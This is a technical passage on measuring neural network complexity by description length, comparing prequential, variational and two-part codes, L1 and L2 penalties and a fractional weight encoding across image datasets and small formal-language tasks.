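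Those 433 bits are about 0.1 percent of the 332,000 bits needed to encode the labels without a model. The gap is also far smaller than the 5,200-bit interpreter in C, so the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee the same ranking in C and in binary lambda calculus. But the three training programs differ only in the choice of channels, and selecting the red one takes perhaps ten characters, or 80 bits. The ranking would reverse only if a language needed at least 433 more bits to read one channel than to read several. The researchers also chose the best of 50 random training settings for each version, but specifying that choice from a shared list takes less than six bits. The red-only network therefore still ranks first in any ordinary language.

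The cancellation is incomplete when the networks need different routines. Suppose data augmentation shortens the encoding of the labels by 600 bits. If the language has a 100-bit command for augmentation, the augmented network's total is 500 bits shorter. If the language has no such command and the routine takes 2,000 bits to write out, the total is 1,400 bits longer. Blier and Ollivier's networks VGGa and VGGb, for example, have the same basic architecture, but only VGGb uses data augmentation and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Different optimizers and architectures cause the same problem.

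One of Blier and Ollivier's comparisons is so close that counting the length of the software would probably reverse it. A large network that has seen few labels can predict worse than uniform guessing, so they let the sender switch between predictors as the data accumulate. Switching between uniform guessing, a small convolutional network, VGGa and VGGb encoded the CIFAR-10 labels in 34,600 bits. Switching between copies of VGGb that had trained for different lengths of time took 34,900. The first encoding is shorter by 300 bits, or 37 characters of text, but it also needs the definition of a second architecture and a second training procedure, which would be hard to fit into 37 characters of ordinary source code.

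Pretrained networks are an extreme case. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki predicted where 37 million photographs were taken. Their average accuracy was 70 percent with a frozen image network pretrained on other data, and 67 percent when they trained everything from scratch. The frozen network, a standard model called ViT-L, has about 300 million weights. Even at one bit per weight, sending it would add about 8 bits per photograph, and three percentage points of accuracy can hardly save that many. In fine-tuning, where researchers train an existing model further on a small dataset, the starting weights are likewise part of the shared protocol. The bits needed to send them cancel in a comparison of two runs only if both start from the same model.

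### Language models

Text datasets are large enough for a compressor to save more bits than its own code takes up. In one public benchmark, entrants compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the size of the program counts too. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip, a common compression tool, reduces the file to about 323 megabytes, and that the leading entry, which uses neural networks, reduces it to 97. The difference is 226 megabytes, or 1.8 billion bits. An extra interpreter of 240,000 bits would add only 0.03 percent to the leading entry's result.

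Pretraining a large language model involves far more text. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and its loss averages 2.5 bits per token. If it reads each token once, it predicts the token before learning from it, so the sum of its losses during training is a prequential codelength. That sum is 25 trillion bits, or about 3 terabytes. A gigabyte of training software would add about 0.03 percent to this codelength.

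A constant that is small compared with the total may still be large compared with the gap between two models. If the models' average losses differ by $\Delta$ bits per prediction over $n$ predictions, the data contribute $n\Delta$ bits to the gap. The table shows the $\Delta$ needed for this contribution to reach 10,000 bits, a plausible value of $a + b$ for two simple languages. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The last row assumes a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens.

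| Dataset | Predictions | Length with no model | Loss difference worth 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 166,000 bits | 0.2 bits |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 199,000 bits | 0.17 bits |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 12.8 million bits | 0.008 bits |
| Language-model pretraining | 10 trillion | 170 trillion bits | One billionth of a bit |

On MNIST, the whole 4,100-bit message averages only 0.07 bits per label, so two networks that both do at least this well differ by at most that much. A constant of 10,000 bits is 0.17 bits per label and could reverse their order. In pretraining, a difference of 0.01 bits per token is 100 billion bits. That is more than twelve times the gigabyte of software, so the model with the lower loss has the shorter description even if the two share no code.

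More data doesn't widen every gap. Suppose two language models behave identically except after one five-token phrase, which never occurs in the training data. Their losses are equal on all 10 trillion tokens, so their total description lengths can differ only in the bits needed to describe the models. If the second model is the first plus an exception for that phrase, specifying the phrase takes about 85 bits and the changed behavior a few more. The gap stays at roughly a hundred bits however much text without the phrase is added, and the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee which model is simpler on machines whose interpreters are longer than that. In ordinary programming languages the first model is still simpler, because the second program contains the same code plus the exception. But if two models fit the data equally well and come from different architectures, they share much less code,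 and which one is simpler can depend on the language even after 10 trillion tokens.

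## Do different codes rank the same networks differently?

Some disagreements between codes can be found without any experiment. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 makes the unit's output ten times larger, and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, but its codelength can be very different.

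| Code | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 10 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 1 | 1.4 bits | 72 bits |
| Laplace prior, standard deviation 1 | 4.1 bits | 20.6 bits |
| 32 bits per weight | 64 bits | 64 bits |

The first two rows give only the part of the codelength that depends on the size of the weights, which is about $0.72w^2$ bits per weight under the Gaussian prior. Rescaling doesn't change the total bits for rounding precision, because the sender can round the incoming weight ten times more coarsely but has to round the outgoing one ten times more finely. Rescaling 60 hidden units in this way adds about 4,200 bits under the Gaussian prior, more than Blier and Ollivier's entire prequential message for the MNIST labels.

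A sender who cares only about the function can choose the equivalent weight setting with the shortest code, which here is 1 and 1 under both priors. The choice of prior still affects how different functions compare. For example, one unit might have incoming weights of 5 and 0 and another 3 and 4, both with an outgoing weight of 1. After rescaling to minimize code length, each unit takes 7.2 bits under the Gaussian prior, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Under the Laplace prior, the first takes 9.1 bits and the second 10.8.

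Encoding the order of the hidden units also wastes bits. The units in a layer of 200 can be arranged in $200!$ orders without changing the network's function. Sending the weights one after another also specifies which order the network uses, which takes $\log_2 200!$, or about 1,245 bits. Two networks of the same width waste the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. But a layer of 100 units wastes only about 525 bits, so under a plain weight code, the order alone adds about 720 more bits to the wider network's description than to the narrower one's.

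### What each code selects on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier compared six codes for the labels of the two image datasets. One, the intrinsic-dimension code, restricts training to a small random subspace of the weights. The sender and receiver generate the subspace from a shared random seed, so the sender transmits only the network's position within it. That takes 290 numbers for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, at 32 bits each. The lengths below are in thousands of bits.

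| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Intrinsic dimension | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
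| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational figures differ slightly within the paper. Its text gives 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10.

The table does not rank a fixed set of networks. The variational and prequential rows each report the network that did best under that code, and the three rows above them report other groups' networks. Those three rows also leave out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network. This omission matters most for the intrinsic-dimension code, which looks shorter than the variational code on MNIST. If its network is right on 90% of the training images and the sender lists the mistakes with their corrections, the list takes about 47,000 bits. That is twice the variational total, and the sender must still transmit the weights. Encoding the labels with the network's predicted probabilities would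 take fewer bits, but probably not few enough to preserve the apparent order.

The best networks under the two codes with complete totals were quite different. According to the paper's main text, the variational code did best with small networks modeled on LeNet, an early design for reading digits. These networks have two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 filters, and the CIFAR-10 version has about 62,000 weights. The prequential code did best with networks of eight convolutional layers on MNIST and thirteen on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier conclude that choosing networks by the variational code leads to smaller ones than choosing by accuracy on held-out data.

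This is weaker evidence of a disagreement than it looks, because the two codes were used to rank different sets of architectures. The only architecture in both sets is a fully connected network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 256 units. It ranked below the convolutional network under the prequential code. The main text implies that the same was true under the variational code, but an appendix says that fully connected networks compressed better under that code. So the paper doesn't settle whether the codes agree on this network.

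The gap between the two codes is easier to establish, at about 18,000 bits on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier don't expect the prior to be a key factor, since Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results. They suggest that training may not have found the best distribution over weights, or that independent Gaussians may describe the uncertainty in the weights badly. The order of the units can explain only a little of the gap, at most 1,135 bits for the LeNet-like network.

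Statistical theory predicts no such gap for a well-behaved model with $d$ parameters. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the lengths of the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the minimum number of bits needed for the labels plus $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for the parameters. The Bayesian code averages the predictions over the prior, and the variational codelength is an upper bound on its length. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this result. The LeNet-like network has about 44,000 weights on MNIST, so the formula would assign them 353,000 bits, 16 times the length of the whole variational message.

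### L1 and L2 penalties as codelengths

A cleaner test scores the same networks under several codes. Two studies of small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, do this with measures that include two standard training penalties. The L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum|w|$ to the loss and the L2 penalty, or weight decay, adds $\lambda\sum w^2$. Both correspond to priors. A Laplace prior with scale $b$ and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ give

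$$-\log_2 p_{\text{Laplace}}(w) = \frac{|w|}{b\ln 2} + \log_2 2b$$

$$-\log_2 p_{\text{Gauss}}(w) = \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2} + \log_2 \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$$

and rounding to steps of width $t$ adds $-\log_2 t$ bits per weight. If all the networks have the same number of weights and the same rounding step, everything except the first term adds up to the same constant for each of them. Ranking networks by loss plus penalty is then the same as ranking them by a two-part codelength. With the loss in total bits and $\lambda = 1$, the L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior with $b = 1.44$, and the L2 penalty to a Gaussian prior with $\sigma = 0.85$.

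The equivalence fails when the networks differ in size. With a step of 1/1,000, an extra weight of exactly zero adds 11.5 bits to the description length under this Laplace code but adds nothing to the L1 penalty.

### A code for weights as fractions

Both studies also use an explicit bit encoding from Lan, Geyer and colleagues' *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). The encoding represents each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by codes for the numerator and denominator. The code for each whole number has as many ones as the number has binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits in total.

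| Weight | As a fraction | Bit encoding | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 bits | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 bits | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 bits | 127 | 16,129 |

The encoding uses more bits for a weight with more digits, whereas the penalties increase with the weight's size. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) argue that this favors the encoding, since a network could in principle store an entire training set in the digits of one tiny weight. The objection is sound against the penalties, but less so against the full Laplace and Gaussian codes, where more digits require a smaller step $t$, which also adds bits.

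### Correct and trained networks for one language

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, compared two networks for the language $a^nb^n$, whose strings are a's followed by the same number of b's. Both are LSTMs, recurrent networks with a built-in memory, and have 108 adjustable parameters. The researchers built the first by hand to count the letters and give the correct probabilities for any $n$, and they call such a correct network "golden". The second was the best network from 3,360 training runs. It was trained on strings up to $n = 21$ and makes its first mistake at $n = 73$. On strings up to $n = 1{,}500$, it predicts 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly.

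The table gives the lowest value of each objective that they found in a small region around each network.

| Objective | Around the golden network | Around the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss plus L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss plus L2 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Loss plus bit encoding | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both penalties rank the trained network first, while the bit encoding ranks the golden network first. The losses are almost equal, so the measure of complexity determines the order. Most of the reversal comes from sixteen weights of size 127 or 254, which the golden network needs to hold its memory gates fully open or shut. Their squares sum to 403,225, but the bit encoding uses only 310 bits for all sixteen.

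The penalties in this experiment correspond to very strange priors because Lan and colleagues add them to the average loss per symbol, not to the total loss. The training set has roughly 5,400 symbols, so an L1 coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a Laplace prior with a scale of about 0.002, under which a weight of 127 is almost impossible.

A fairer Gaussian code would fit its width to each network, giving a standard deviation of about 61 for the golden network and 2 for the trained one. With the same rounding step for both, the trained network would still have the shorter description, but only by about 5 bits per weight, or about 530 bits in total. Rounding the weights in the golden network's gates to whole numbers hardly changes how the gates behave. If the trained network needs several more bits of precision per weight, the Gaussian code could give the golden network the shorter description,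 as the bit encoding does. The experiment shows that these particular measures disagree, but not that every reasonable Gaussian code disagrees with the bit encoding.

Lan and colleagues also report that the golden network is the best point in its neighborhood under the bit encoding, but not under the penalties. This result is less informative because they explored 2,601 points on a plane through the network, and a random step turns a simple weight such as 127/1 into a fraction with a much longer code. Almost any network with simple weights would score best in such a test, whether or not it solved the task.

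### Six languages

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six small languages: $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$, matched parentheses (Dyck-1), matched parentheses and brackets (Dyck-2), nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they had a golden network that reproduces the correct probabilities.

One experiment kept the layout of each golden network fixed and changed its weights with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many copies and keeps those with better scores. Because the layout is fixed, the L1 and L2 penalties are true codelengths up to a constant. Each cell below gives the result for the golden network, followed by the result for the network that the algorithm selected with the L1 penalty.

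| Task | Bit encoding | L1 | L2 | Training data, in bits | Test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139 / 217 | 7.0 / 4.0 | 15.0 / 5.4 | 1,532 / 1,529 | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241 / 362 | 11.3 / 5.1 | 16.4 / 8.4 | 1,484 / 1,483 | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 / 259 | 7.0 / 6.6 | 15.0 / 8.3 | 1,544 / 1,537 | 0.0% / 1.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 / 1,202 | 27.3 / 31.3 | 35.1 / 33.0 | 2,122 / 2,065 | 0.0% / 2.8% |
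| Additions | 967 / 1,420 | 47.8 / 16.9 | 54.7 / 15.2 | 2,581 / 2,556 | 0.1% / 0.4% |
| Toy English | 870 / 1,491 | 49.0 / 27.7 | 61.0 / 22.5 | 2,233 / 2,187 | 0.0% / 12.7% |

The golden network is simpler under the bit encoding in all six tasks. The other network is simpler under the L2 penalty in all six and under the L1 penalty in five. The exception is Dyck-2, where the L1 penalty (a Laplace code) and the L2 penalty (a Gaussian code) rank the two networks in opposite orders.

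With $\lambda = 1$ and the code length of the training data included, the selected network scores better under both penalties in every task, while the golden network always scores better under the bit encoding. The golden network also has the lower test loss in every task, although the difference is tiny for $a^nb^n$ and $a^nb^nc^n$. In the last three tasks, the selected network assigns zero probability to some symbol that occurs, which would make its test loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with $10^{-10}$.

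On toy English, the selected network encodes the training data in 46 fewer bits than the golden network by fitting accidents of the sample. The bit encoding needs 621 more bits for the weights that achieve this, whereas the L1 penalty is 21 lower. A Laplace code with a fixed fine step encodes the golden network's weights to more digits than they need, and the selected network can use those digits without lengthening its code. A Laplace code that let the sender choose a coarser step for the golden network would narrow the disagreement.

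In a second experiment, the algorithm could also add and remove units and connections. The networks it selected with the L1 and L2 penalties had longer bit encodings than the golden network in all six tasks. Their penalties were lower than the golden network's in four tasks but higher on Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. For Dyck-1, the network selected with L1 had an L1 penalty of 25.6, against 7.0 for the golden network. It was selected because it fit the training data better by 56 bits.

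### Did the encoding suit the golden networks?

Four of the six golden networks came from searches that favored networks with short encodings, which makes the encoding's success on those tasks less impressive. Abudy and colleagues took the networks for $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and Dyck-2 from the 2021 study by Lan and colleagues, whose search minimized this encoding plus the loss, and they found the Dyck-1 network in a similar search. They built the other two, for additions and toy English, by hand. Those two also rank first against the L1 selections, by 427 and 575 bits in total, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers found the networks.

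The encoding also includes choices made by hand. To build in "an intuitive measure of simplicity", the 2021 study set a cost for each function that a unit can apply to its input:

- nothing for passing the input on unchanged
- 2 bits for squaring
- 4 bits for ReLU, for the S-shaped sigmoid and for rounding down
- 8 bits for a step from 0 to 1

For Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues also allowed units that multiply and units that take the remainder after division by 3, because the golden network uses them. Building these operations into the code shortens the golden network's description.

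Lan and colleagues set the LSTM's large weights to 127 instead of 128 to save bits under the encoding. This saves 2 bits on each of the sixteen weights, or 32 bits in total. That is too few to change the ranking, because the gap between the golden and the trained LSTM is about 1,960 bits.

The treatment of precision matters far more. Abudy and colleagues also trained some golden networks further by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Without any penalty, the golden network for $a^nb^n$ changed as follows.

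| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bit encoding of the weights | 274 | 5,524 |
| L1 penalty | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| L2 penalty | 719 | 729 |
| Training data, in bits | 1,532 | 1,529 |
| Test loss above optimum | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The network barely changed, but its codelength became twenty times longer because small steps had turned simple fractions into complicated ones. Rounding the weights back would save nearly all of the 5,250 extra bits and add only about 3 bits to the encoding of the data, so most of the increase comes from digits that the predictions don't need. The variational code is designed to avoid encoding such digits. For their LSTM, Lan and colleagues convert every trained weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000, regardless of the precision the network needs, so the trained network's codelength may be inflated in the same way.

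The encoding doesn't always rank the correct ("golden") network first. When the algorithm could change the layout, it found a Dyck-2 network that takes 327 bits to encode, compared with 579 for the golden network, and needs only 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings. Its total is 243 bits shorter, but its test loss is 2.0% above the optimum. On toy English, the encoding also ranked a shorter network above the golden one, although the shorter network gives zero probability to some valid symbols.

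More data would probably correct the first mistake. Gaining 9 bits per 500 strings, the golden Dyck-2 network would catch up after about 14,000 strings. The 2021 study used 20,000 strings for this language.

### Where measures of complexity agree

Different measures of complexity agree much better on very small problems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 output bits specifies each function completely, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions.

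The researchers gave a network of ten hidden layers random weights 100 million times and counted how often it computed each function. These frequencies estimate a prior $P(f)$ over functions, and therefore a code with lengths $-\log_2 P(f)$. They compared it with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the 128-bit string, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along it. Many file compressors use the same idea. The probabilities follow a bound of the form

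$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is the complexity and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on the function. Functions with complex strings are therefore exponentially rarer.

Measures other than Lempel-Ziv complexity give similar results. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that the probability of a function also correlates with the size of the smallest logical expression for it, and with two measures of how easily a change in the input flips the output. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 study, adds that several of these measures correlate well with one another. The published version concludes that nothing fundamental depends on the choice of Lempel-Ziv complexity.

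Some of this agreement comes from extreme cases. A function that always answers "no" is simple by any sensible measure, and a random table of outputs is complex by nearly all of them. But the agreement also extends to less extreme cases. Among functions that answer "yes" exactly half the time, the one with outputs 0101... still appears far more often than the average one.

The direct evidence covers only the most probable functions. A function is unlikely to appear in 100 million draws if its probability is much below one in 100 million, a codelength of about 27 bits. An average function has a probability of $2^{-128}$, a codelength of 128 bits, so the relation between complexity and probability is an extrapolation for most of the range.

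The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple string can still be improbable. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five inputs and 32-bit strings. The function 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in 100 million draws, although its string is about as regular as 0011 repeated eight times. With the inputs in their usual order, 0011... copies the fourth input, whereas 1001... outputs 1 only when the last two inputs are equal. The two functions have similar Lempel-Ziv complexity but different lengths under the code that random weights define.

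Parity is a similar case. It asks whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd, and a very short program can compute it for any number of inputs. But flipping any single input always flips the answer, so by the sensitivity measures parity is as complex as a function can be. (Shaw and colleagues also use parity in an experiment with transformers.)

Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Under a scrambled order, the output string of a function that copies one input bit looks random. Mingard and colleagues reply that specifying such an order would take extra bits. Their defence is reasonable, since an arbitrary order of 128 inputs takes about 716 bits to specify and the whole table of outputs takes only 128. But it applies only if the order counts as part of the description and not as part of the shared protocol.

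### The same order with different gaps

Two codes can agree that one function is simpler than another but disagree about how much simpler. Mingard and colleagues tested the effect of such a disagreement by comparing standard deviations of 1 and 8 for the random starting weights of networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. Both settings favor simple functions. Even at 8, the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one, which makes their codelength about 83 bits shorter.

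The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network that started with the wider distribution made many more mistakes. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

The gaps between codelengths matter because there are more complex functions than simple ones, roughly $2^K$ of complexity $K$. If each has a codelength of $K$ bits, and so a probability of $2^{-K}$, all levels of complexity receive about the same total probability. If another code gives each function $0.8K$ bits plus a constant, it ranks the functions in the same order, and the two sets of lengths correlate perfectly. But the functions of complexity 100 now have $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much total probability as those of complexity 0. Before training, a network with this prior will almost always compute a complex function,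 and many complex functions also fit the training data. A high correlation between two measures therefore doesn't guarantee that they predict the same generalization.

For images, there is even less evidence that different codes agree. Mingard and colleagues report that networks whose starting weights are drawn from a wider distribution also generalize worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On these datasets they measured complexity in only one way, by estimating how densely the boundaries between predicted classes lie among the images. The 2023 version of their paper notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet compared different complexity measures on these two datasets.

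## Does the prequential code avoid the choice?

The prequential code needs no prior over weights, but it does need a prior over label sequences. Multiplying the probabilities that the successive networks give to the correct labels yields a probability for the whole sequence:

$$Q_{\text{preq}}(y^n \mid x^n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{\hat\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The prequential code assigns each label sequence a probability $Q_{\text{preq}}$ and a codelength of $-\log_2 Q_{\text{preq}}$. These probabilities sum to one over all possible label sequences, because each network's predictions sum to one over the classes. Choosing a learning algorithm therefore means choosing a prior over label sequences, and an algorithm can give some sequences shorter codes only by giving others longer ones.

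The architecture, initial weights, optimizer, stopping rule, data augmentation, random seed, example order and retraining schedule are all part of the shared protocol, and each can affect this prior. In the extreme case, sender and receiver agree on initial weights that already fit the CIFAR-10 labels and on a learning rate of zero. The labels then take almost no bits to encode, just as on a universal machine with the labels built in. Fixing the algorithm before anyone sees the labels rules this out, but still leaves many ordinary algorithms to choose from. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* acknowledges in a footnote that a learning algorithm "can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about the task".

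### How training changes the length

Blier and Ollivier cite the gap between VGGa and VGGb on CIFAR-10 as the effect of the training procedure, since only VGGb used data augmentation and batch normalization. (Batch normalization also adds operations to the network, so the architectures are not quite identical.)

Bornschein and colleagues measured such effects one at a time on a similar network. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. Forward calibration adjusts a single number that sets how confident the predictions are. Weight standardization gives every convolutional filter's weights the same mean and spread.

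| Technique added | CIFAR-10 codelength |
|---|---|
| None | 46,700 bits |
| Label smoothing | 46,300 bits |
| Forward calibration | 45,900 bits |
| Weight standardization | 38,100 bits |
| All three | 33,600 bits |

Their best run took 31,900 bits, 30% less than VGGb's 45,300, although the error rate on test images fell only from 6.7% to 5.8%.

Training settings can also change which architecture gives the shortest code. On ImageNet, a random search over settings gave 3.19 million bits for the 50-layer ResNet-50 and 2.84 million for the 101-layer ResNet-101. With hand-tuned settings, ResNet-50 needed 2.78 million bits, fewer than ResNet-101 in the random search. Bornschein and colleagues list no hand-tuned run of ResNet-101, which might have given a shorter code still.

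The retraining schedule affects the code length because each block of labels is encoded with a network trained only on earlier blocks. Suppose the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ examples. Retraining only when the data have doubled, as Blier and Ollivier did, makes the code about 21% longer than retraining after every example. Yang and colleagues used up to 40 blocks, each increasing the data by about 14%, which would add only 3%.

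A schedule also has to specify whether each network starts afresh or continues training from the previous one. *A Compression Perspective* starts afresh, while Yang and colleagues continue. Bornschein and colleagues found that continuous training usually gave shorter codes for the same amount of computation, but on CIFAR-100, starting afresh gave shorter codes when computation was plentiful.

The order of the examples also changes the code length from a single run. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that random shuffling leaves the expected length unchanged, and recommends using the same order, or an average over orders, in every comparison.

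### The slow start of large networks

A large network trained on a handful of examples may fit them perfectly and then make confident mistakes on the next ones, and each of those mistakes takes many bits to correct. On CIFAR-10, VGGb needed fewer bits per label than uniform guessing after about 1,000 labels, but its total code length didn't fall below that of uniform guessing until about 5,000 labels.

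Extra bits on the early labels can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose a large network needs 5,000 more bits than a small one to encode the first 1,000 labels, and 0.1 fewer bits for each label after that. It would need another 50,000 labels to catch up, but CIFAR-10's training set has only 49,000 left. The small network therefore gets the shorter code, even though the large one predicts better on 98% of the labels.

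Switching between models removes most of the excess code length, even when the models share one architecture. When Blier and Ollivier let the sender choose only the number of passes through the data used to train VGGb, the code shrank by 23%, almost as much as with four different predictors. Sending this choice takes only about 43 bits, with ten options for each of 13 blocks. The shorter code brought no gain in final test accuracy, which stayed at 93.3%.

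Early losses are sometimes informative. In Bornschein and colleagues' experiment with superimposed digits, the losses on roughly the first 2,000 of the 100,000 examples determined the ranking, which was correct. By contrast, a better stopping rule removes most of VGGb's early losses.

Not all large networks start slowly, either. Bornschein and colleagues found that ResNet-101 had an advantage from the beginning of ImageNet, and that narrowing a network on CIFAR-100 hurt its predictions throughout. They calibrated the networks' confidence as training went on, which limits the damage from early mistakes. Whether a network starts slowly therefore depends on both the network and its training procedure, and a ranking by prequential codelength compares combinations of the two.

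### Three lengths for one network

To obtain a length for the network alone, researchers estimate how many bits the labels would take for someone who already had the final network, and subtract this from the whole codelength. They disagree about which loss to use for the estimate:

- Yang and colleagues use the final network's loss on its own training labels, which gives the regret.
- *Excess Description Length* uses the loss on separate test examples, multiplied by the number of training labels.
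- *A Compression Perspective* uses the asymptotic loss, the level at which the learning curve flattens out.

The asymptotic loss is an idealization. The formula in *A Compression Perspective* uses the final network's loss on the training labels, but for networks that are still improving, the paper uses the last held-out loss on the curve. The two losses agree only if the curve has flattened and the network has not memorized its training data.

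Suppose a network learns from 8,000 labels, and the sender encodes them in four blocks.

| Labels in block | Bits per label | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 4,000 |

Network A's message takes 12,000 bits. After training on all 8,000 labels, the network has a training loss of 0.1 bits per label and a test loss of 0.8, and its loss would level off at 0.5 with unlimited data. Network B comes from a procedure that discourages memorization, and its message takes 12,800 bits. It has a training loss of 0.6 and a test loss of 0.8, and its loss would level off at 0.7.

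| Loss subtracted | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 11,200 bits | 8,000 bits |
| Test loss | 5,600 bits | 6,400 bits |
| Asymptotic loss | 8,000 bits | 7,200 bits |

The length of A varies by a factor of two depending on what one subtracts. Networks A and B predict equally well on test examples, but A is simpler than B if one subtracts the test loss and more complex if one subtracts either of the other two quantities.

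Regret and excess description length differ on random labels. A network that memorizes the 50,000 random labels of a CIFAR-10-sized dataset has a training loss near zero, so its regret is at least about 166,000 bits. All of those bits are in the weights, but none of them help with new examples. *Excess Description Length* argues that its measure should be near zero for random labels, because the network has learned nothing that transfers. The measure can be negative if the network's test predictions after training are worse than the predictions it made along the way.

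None of the three subtractions produces a message from which a receiver could decode the network without the labels. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give two reasons why the result isn't a rigorous length either. The usual justification for subtracting is that the Kolmogorov complexity of a network equals that of the network and data together, minus that of the data given the network, up to small terms. First, a measured codelength is only an upper bound on a complexity, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound. If the complexities behind the 5,600 bits for network A were 11,000 for the network and data together and 4,000 for the data given the network, the true figure would be 7,000 bits, which is more than the estimate. Second, even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far longer to run than the training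 did.

### What the regret bounds

Yang and colleagues prove a more limited statement about the regret $R$. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $\theta$ the final weights. $P$ is the true distribution of labels given the inputs, and $T$ is the joint distribution of labels and weights that results when labels come from $P$ and the algorithm trains on them. The theorem assumes that

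$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) \ge T(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

On the left is the probability that the trained network gives to its training labels. On the right is the probability that someone who knew only the inputs and the final weights should give to those labels. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge I_T(\theta; Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{preq}})\big]$$

The term $I_T$ is the information that the weights contain about the labels. It equals the average number of bits needed to send the weights with a code built from $T(\theta \mid X)$, minus the bits that bits-back coding recovers from any randomness in training. The last term is the average penalty for predicting with the prequential networks instead of the true distribution, and it is never negative.

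The proof starts from $R = \log_2 (p_\theta / Q_{\text{preq}})$. Under the condition, replacing $p_\theta$ with $T(Y \mid X,\theta)$ gives a lower bound. Bayes' rule then gives $T(Y \mid X,\theta)/P(Y \mid X) = T(\theta \mid X,Y)/T(\theta \mid X)$, and the logarithm of this ratio averages to $I_T$. The remaining factor, $P/Q_{\text{preq}}$, gives the divergence.

For example, suppose 16 label sequences are equally likely and a deterministic algorithm maps four of them to each of four weight settings. The weights then take 2 bits. Given the weights, the actual labels have probability 1/4, so the condition holds if the network gives them at least that probability. Encoding the labels then takes at least 4 bits on average before training and at most 2 afterwards, so the regret is at least 2 bits, as the theorem requires.

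The condition fails if the network fits its labels badly. It also fails if the weights identify the labels almost completely, since the right-hand side is then close to 1. This second failure matters little, because the right-hand side is never more than 1. The bound can therefore be wrong by at most the average final training loss, which is tiny for a network that has memorized its labels. Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, because $T$ has no formula for a real training algorithm.

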